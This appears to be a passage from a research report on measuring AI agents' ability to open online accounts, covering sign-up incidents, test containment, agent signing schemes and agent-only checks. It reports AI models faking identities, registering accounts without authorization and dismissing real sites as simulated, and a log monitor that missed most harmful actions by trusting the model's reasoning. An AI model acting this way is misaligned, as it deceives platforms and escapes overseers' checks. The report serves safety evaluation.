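These cases add evidence about picture puzzles and persistence. In 2023, GPT-4 could not see a CAPTCHA and had to hire somebody to solve it. Three years later, GPT-5.6 Sol got past four in one run, and Mythos 5 passed at least one after a long struggle. Both could also look for another provider when one turned them away, which a test of a single sign-up page does not allow. The older tests showed fairly accurately whether an agent could pass a particular check, but they were a poor guide to whether an agent given a day would end up with any account that served its purpose.

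The cases still do not separate the effect of better models from the effects of longer runs and freer choice. Separating them would require giving an older model the same 1,881 actions and the same open connection, which few organizations would want to do after these incidents.

### Containment and realism

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time of the incident but no longer is. AISI now requires its evaluators to justify such access in each case, and is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. AISI (2026) bases these changes on the principle that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models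 without the hacking safeguards, and has added monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

Evaluators can easily adapt many hacking tests to such rules. If agents need the internet only to download tools, the evaluator can put copies on a local server. This doesn't work for a sign-up test, because an outside company's reaction is part of what the test measures. A live test also leaves data on that company's systems, often an account in the name of a person who does not exist. GitHub confirmed to AISI that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service. Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against the risks, and account creation is one of the harder cases.

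One compromise is to let the agent reach only a short list of approved sites. This keeps the real checks on those sites and prevents most accidents elsewhere, but it removes the agent's alternatives. If Mythos 5 had been able to reach only PyPI and three email providers that all required a phone number, it would not have gotten a mailbox and its run would have failed. Evaluators should report a result from an approved list as the success rate on those sites, not as the agent's ability to get an account somewhere.

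Evaluators can also have a person approve each registration before the agent submits it, preferably with the platform's permission. This keeps the agent from doing harm with an account before its registration is approved. However, some checks only take effect on submission, so the evaluator has to approve at least some attempts to learn anything about the admission rate.

Anthropic tried one of its monitoring systems, which reviews logs after the fact, on the registry run. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. A monitor for a live sign-up test should probably judge what the agent submits to the site and read the agent's explanation separately.

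Most evaluators will probably rely more on simulation, and these incidents can help them build better simulations. RepliBench simulated one registration at one company. A larger simulation based on the registry run could include several email providers with different requirements, a phone service that charges money, and a registry that accepts some addresses and refuses others. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could build on its analysis, and it records in detail the order in which an agent met these obstacles. An evaluator could test whether agents in the simulation get stuck at similar points.

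Willingness is harder to measure in a simulated test. Anthropic rebuilt elements of the incidents in simulation and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, a category that includes faking an identity. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. In every harmful run, the model correctly judged that the situation was fake in some way. The software that ran the scenarios also actively tried to provoke bad behavior. The percentages are therefore a doubtful guide to how often these models would invent an identity on a real sign-up page.

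Training may add to the problem. Anthropic's models practice on many imitation websites, and in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training runs, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying the site was not real. Elsewhere in training, it gave the same justification for submitting made-up personal details to application forms. An agent with that habit might register more readily on a copy of a sign-up page than on the original. Some models in RepliBench instead refused once they noticed the simulation, so evaluators cannot correct the score by assuming that simulation always biases it in the same direction.

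AISI's researchers draw a stricter conclusion and recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence even if the model writes that it knows it is in one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replicated the July incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar but weaker results.

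That advice is good for judging whether an agent would lie on a registration form, but it doesn't help with the admission rate, which in a simulation is only the designer's guess about a real company. Measuring the real rate still requires sending an agent to the live page or persuading the company to share its data.

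## What changes when agents identify themselves to websites

With most checks, platforms have to guess whether a visitor is automated, so an agent's score on a sign-up test depends partly on how well it passes for a person. Some agents now declare that they are agents and offer proof of where they come from. This agent identification gives websites a new reason to treat two equally skilled agents differently.

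### One signed request, step by step

The main scheme for agents to identify themselves to websites is Web Bot Auth. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out its current draft. The agent's operator keeps a private key and uses it to sign web requests. Anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature, but not to produce one.

Suppose an agent asks an email provider for its registration page.

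1. The operator has already published its public key in a file, called a key directory, at a web address it controls.
2. The agent adds three headers (short lines of information that travel with a request). One gives the directory's address. Another lists which parts of the request the signature covers, when it was made, when it expires and which key to use. The third is the signature.
3. The email provider fetches the directory, unless it has a recent copy.
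4. It checks the signature with the public key. The result is "verified", "invalid" or, if it cannot get the information it needs, "unverified".
5. It applies its own policy, which may be to serve the page, show a puzzle or refuse.

The signature has to cover at least the name of the website or the full address of the page. If it covers only the website's name, anyone who copies it can reuse it on any page of that site until it expires, so Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. The signature doesn't have to cover the content of a form, so a signed registration request may not cover the name and email address that the agent typed in.

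### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a certain web address signed the request. If the address belongs to chatgpt.com, a site can reasonably conclude that the request came from OpenAI's systems. If the address is unfamiliar, the signature only lets the site recognize the same party next time. Meunier and Major state that the signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request.

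Fingerprint's *Authenticated vs verified vs authorized* (2026) separates three questions a site might ask. At a sign-up page, they are whether the credential is valid, whether it belongs to the company it seems to belong to, and whether a user asked for this account. Web Bot Auth lets the site answer the first and helps with the second, but the site needs other evidence for the third.

Many services also want to know whether one person is opening one account or 500. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* calls an agent service with many users an "intermediary" and calls the problem "transitive trust", because a site may trust the company that runs the agent without trusting everyone who uses it. If such a service sends 500 signed requests for new accounts, the signatures would look the same whether the requests came from 500 customers or one. Cloudflare is experimenting with forwarding information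 about the end user.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on the scheme. The group's charter, published on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, excludes authenticating the end user, describing a bot's intent, tracking reputations and detecting bots that do not take part. These cover most of what a service tries to find out at sign-up, so it could accept a signature and still have good reason to demand a phone number.

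Companies sometimes promise more than signing can prove. A signature can show that Browserbase, which rents out browsers for agents to use, vouched for its customers' intentions, but not that those intentions are good. Browserbase nonetheless writes that signing will let it assert its customers' "good intentions" in a cryptographically secure way.

### Who signs and who checks

The IETF approved the working group on 23 October 2025 and scheduled the main specifications to go to its approval body in April 2026. The September 2026 draft was still a working document, but companies have not waited for the final version.

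According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, ChatGPT's cloud browser signs its requests. Akamai and Cloudflare, which deliver pages for many websites, check those signatures automatically, as do the bot-detection company HUMAN and the web host Vercel. In 2025, Cloudflare's *The age of agents* announced the company's first group of signed agents, which also included Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Block's agent Goose. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reported in May 2026 that Google signed only some of its agents' requests and advised sites to keep relying mainly on older methods, such as checking IP addresses.

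A site that recognizes an agent can still turn it away. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* explains that Akamai checks the agent's signature, and each customer then chooses whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the agent.

Payment companies are building on the same scheme. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as a layer on top of Web Bot Auth that lets merchants identify registered agents, link them to particular consumers and control payments. Linking an agent to a known customer is close to what a sign-up page needs, but the protocol is for shopping.

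It is unclear how much a signature helps at registration. OpenAI encourages sites that use HUMAN's products to let its browser through sign-in and checkout, but does not mention sign-up. Cloudflare sorts recognized bots by what they do, with a category for checkout and other transactions but none for opening accounts. A service may still admit signed agents at registration under its own policy, so an evaluator has to check each site.

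### Three conditions for a sign-up test

Attempts to open an account now fall into three conditions.

| Condition | What the site learns from the scheme | What could move the agent out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed and recognized | The request comes from an agent on a list the site uses | Removal from the list, or a fault in checking signatures |
| Signed but unknown | The signature is valid, but the address is unfamiliar | Enrollment with a company that keeps such a list |
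| Unsigned | Nothing | The operator starts to sign requests |

In an invented example, two agents each have a task skill of 0.90. The first agent's maker has enrolled it, and a group of sites admits it 80% of the time. The second agent is unsigned, and the same sites admit it 30% of the time. The first scores 72% and the second 27%, and the whole difference comes from enrollment and how the sites respond to it.

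Signing can also lower an agent's evaluation score, because it removes any doubt that the visitor is automated. When Cloudflare launched its signed-agent category, its own hosted browser was already signing its requests but still always received a bot score of 1, which Cloudflare gives to traffic it is sure is automated. A site that blocks everything with a low bot score would therefore have blocked this browser every time, unless the site's owner had made an exception. If the sites in the example blocked low bot scores without exceptions, the enrolled agent would score zero and the unsigned one would still score 27%.

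Enrollment, like a developer's choice of cloud, is part of the product for a customer, but it confounds comparisons of language models. An evaluator can remove this confounder by running both models in the same browser service.

An evaluator may not know whether an agent is identifying itself to websites. According to Cloudflare's *Automatic request headers*, every request from the company's hosted browser carries a signature proving that it came from that service. Unrelated agents that use the service therefore share one identity, and an agent that moves to another service changes identity even if its model and instructions stay the same.

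Whether an agent's requests are signed can even change within a run. Google signs only some requests, so an agent might load a registration page with a signature and submit the form without one. OpenAI tells site owners to make sure that proxies, the intermediate servers that pass traffic along, preserve the three headers. If an evaluator records traffic through a proxy, that proxy could also strip the headers and leave a recognized agent unsigned. Evaluators should therefore log the headers on the request that submits the form, as it leaves their systems.

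Recognition can also lapse for reasons unrelated to the agent. Fingerprint's *Bot directory* lists Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore browser as signed but adds that signed detection is "temporarily paused". Meunier and Major warn that if an operator's key directory goes offline, requests that depend on it can become unverified at many sites at once. An evaluator would see one agent fail on several unrelated services in the same hour and could easily mistake this for a fault in the agent.

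An agent's measured success can rise over time as more sites accept its signature. Suppose an agent with a task skill of 0.90 gets into 90% of sites that accept its signature and 30% of the others. If 40% of the sites in a test accept it, the agent's end-to-end success is about 49%. If 70% accept it a year later, the figure is about 65%. The rise would look like better AI, although the agent is the same and no site has become worse at detecting bots.

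### Agents that hide what they are

Signing is voluntary, and someone who wants ten thousand fake profiles has no reason to do it. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognize them, and they acknowledge that an agent can abandon one address and start again with another.

Testing a signed agent reveals little about how often a fraudster's disguised agent would succeed, and the result can be too high or too low. A service might admit 95% of signed agents and 5% of disguised ones, or it might block every signed agent and miss most of the disguised ones. To estimate what a fraudster could do, an evaluator has to test unsigned agents with the browsers, addresses and phone numbers that a fraudster could buy.

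Signed tests are relevant to two kinds of misuse. A fraudster could be a paying customer of a recognized agent service, and an AI system could misbehave while running inside its developer's own signed browser. In both cases, the signature gives the site a company to contact and an address to block. But an AI system that had copied itself to another machine without the private key could only publish a new key at an address with no reputation, and it would need somewhere to host the file.

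Widespread signing could put unsigned agents at a disadvantage. Akamai's *Bot Management for the Agentic Era* warns that legitimate agents without authentication may end up in the same category as malicious bots. Meunier and Major argue that a missing signature is not evidence of anything, since most requests do not carry one. People's browsers do not sign requests either, so a site that refused all unsigned visitors would lose nearly all its customers. As long as sites admit unsigned visitors, a well-disguised agent can still pass as a human one.

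### Accounts that agents open for a known user

Other schemes identify the user. Cloudflare (2026) announced on 30 April that agents can open Cloudflare accounts on behalf of users, through a protocol it designed with the payments company Stripe. The protocol does not require the agent to get past a sign-up page.

The user logs in to Stripe. The agent looks up the available services in a catalog and requests one. Stripe then attests to the user's identity, and Cloudflare creates an account if the user's email address does not already have one. The agent gets access credentials, and Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token so that the agent never handles a card number. The user must accept Cloudflare's terms of service and may have to add a payment method, but nobody has to fill in a form.

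InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* (2026) says agents create these accounts "autonomously". The agent does perform its steps on its own, but the account belongs to a person whom Stripe has identified. When Claude Mythos 5 registered with the Python software registry using a disposable email address, no person had agreed to hold the account. Counting both as successes would put the use of an authorized service in the same category as the kind of event that safety researchers worry about.

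In the Stripe system, a competent agent should succeed nearly every time if its user is logged in and never if it has no user, so its score depends almost entirely on whether the evaluator supplied a logged-in user. Each trial also needs a new user. Once an email address has a Cloudflare account, the system requests permission to use that account instead of opening another, so a second run with the same user doesn't test registration.

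A more general protocol, auth.md, offers agents several ways to register. A service posts a short text file with registration instructions for agents. According to mdskills' *What is auth.md?*, the login company WorkOS published the protocol in May 2026, with Cloudflare and the web-data company Firecrawl as launch partners.

WorkOS's *For apps* describes three routes.

| Route | Who vouches for the user | What the agent gets | What can stop an unattended run |
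|---|---|---|---|
| Verified by the agent's provider | A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic | Access to the user's account | The user last logged in with the provider over an hour ago (the default limit) |
| Claimed by email | The user, who logs in and types a six-digit code | Nothing until the user has done so | Nobody enters the code in time (ten minutes in the example) |
| Anonymous start | Nobody | Limited permissions, such as reading data | The registration expires before a user claims it |

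The first route also requires the user to log in and confirm the connection if their email address matches an existing account that isn't linked to the provider. Without this safeguard, any trusted provider could take over an account by asserting its owner's email address.

An unattended overnight test could fail on either of the first two routes, however skilled the agent is. These failures are evidence that the safeguards work. Only the anonymous start resembles an account the agent holds itself, and it is limited and temporary. It would count as a success if the survival window were zero, but as a failure if the test checked after it had expired unclaimed.

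These routes are not yet available everywhere. WorkOS's *Agent Registration* notes that the company has to enable the feature for each customer. Evaluators who test them should report accounts opened for a verified user separately from accounts the agent holds alone, and state whether a person took part.

Delegated registration also changes what a safety evaluation should measure. Stripe's project page lists services including Neon, PostHog and HeyGen, so an agent that controlled one logged-in Stripe session might obtain accounts at many companies without facing their sign-up checks. Cloudflare reports a default spending limit of $100 a month for each provider, which would still allow $1,000 a month across ten providers. The difficult step for an AI system acting without permission would then be getting control of the first account, and a test that supplied that account would skip that step.

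### Checks that admit only agents

Some services are meant for agents. Xu and colleagues list Moltbook, a social network for agents, and ClawTasks, a marketplace where agents hire one another, and report that such platforms do not verify that their users are agents. Earlier attempts to verify this used tasks such as decoding text or computing a hash, which a ten-line script can do.

Their alternative, aCAPTCHA, sets a task that an AI agent can do easily but a person cannot finish in time. The agent has to read three linked passages, averaging 682 tokens (word fragments), and answer a question about each within 15 seconds. The passages scatter the relevant facts and suggest wrong conclusions, so that a simple script cannot pick out the answer.

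The researchers tested the protocol with Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, in 20 sessions. The median response took 7.1 seconds, and 18 sessions (90%) stayed within the time limit. The 90% figure ignores wrong answers, which ended some sessions early. Twenty complete sessions would have produced 60 rounds, but the researchers recorded 47. If those 47 include the rounds with wrong answers, each early exit skipped at most two rounds, so at least seven sessions failed and at most 13 (65%) passed. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the agent completes the protocol reliably.

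The researchers estimated from reading and typing speeds, without testing any people, that a person would need at least 148 seconds per round. It is very plausible that nobody could finish in 15 seconds unaided, but a person could pass by handing the passages to an agent, so passing shows that an agent is available but doesn't show that it is acting alone.

On a service with such a check, a human baseline would be close to zero, so evaluators could no longer use it to tell whether a sign-up was possible. Success would also depend partly on speed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate agents with small models or slow connections may fail, so the same model could pass when served by one provider but time out when served by another.

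### Making agents pay in computing time

Platforms could also let agents in but make each visit take a lot of computation. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) proposes text puzzles that force a language model to generate a lot of reasoning before it gets access. The paper mentions floods of fake accounts among the problems web agents can cause.

Each puzzle starts from a random word and subject area and combines wordplay with general knowledge. For leading models of the time, solving the puzzles cost up to 9.2 times as much as generating them. On a test website, the Browser Use agent solved all the puzzles in two to five minutes, while people took 11 minutes and solved only some of them.

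A pass-or-fail score wouldn't measure the effect of such a gate, because the agent still gets in. The useful measure is the cost per account. If a gate added three cents to each registration, one account would still be practically free, but 10,000 accounts would cost an extra $300. We can't tell from the 9.2-fold ratio whether that would deter anyone, because it compares the agent's cost with the website's, not with the value of a fake account.

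The puzzles are so hard for people that a website can't show them to everyone, so it first has to identify which visitors are agents, either from their signatures or through its own detection. An honest agent that signs its requests might then have to solve a puzzle, while one that passes for a person would avoid it. An evaluator who compared the two would find the honest agent slower and more expensive, even if both used the same model.

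### Gatekeeping and privacy

Critics object that a few companies could end up deciding which agents can use the web. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signatures in principle but describes Cloudflare's program as centralized and curated. Operators have to apply, meet its policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and they can lose their listing if their traffic drops off. A research agent that runs 200 sign-ups and then stops would be a poor fit for such a program, so most academic tests may fall under the "signed but unknown" condition.

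The protocol itself has no gatekeeper, as supporters can point out, but that doesn't prevent a single company's list from determining which agents many sites accept. Meunier and Major require no prior relationship between an agent and a website, and any site can fetch a public key and make its own decision. Under its IETF charter, the working group must also avoid architectural bottlenecks and address the effects on the openness of the web. However, many websites leave decisions about agents to their bot-management company. In the September 2026 survey of 555 online businesses, a single service accounted for about half of the sites that challenged or refused agents.

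The privacy objection is that signatures let sites link an operator's visits. Meunier and Major accept that their protocol reduces anonymity and advise operators to use keys that represent a company or a role, not a person. This protects the customers of a large service much better than it protects someone who runs an agent for personal use, because that person's key in practice identifies them.

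*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) instead proposes that an organization called an anchor vet the agent's operator and issue an endorsement. The agent then proves to a website that it has a valid endorsement without revealing which one. The site learns that some client of that anchor is visiting, but the proof does not identify the client or link its visits, so the site cannot use it to single out one operator for blocking.

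In return, sites lose the ability to keep lists of individual bots or to audit what each one does. They can still limit use, because an endorsement works only once per site within a set period. A service could in principle use this to cap registrations without knowing who is registering, although an operator could get around the cap by collecting several endorsements if they were easy to obtain. Rescorla and Barnes caution that their design is at an early stage and has not had significant security analysis.

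Anonymous credentials would remove one reason why repeated trials affect one another, because the site could not tell from the credential that the same agent had returned. The site could still recognize the agent's browser or internet address, and the usage limit might end the test after a few runs.
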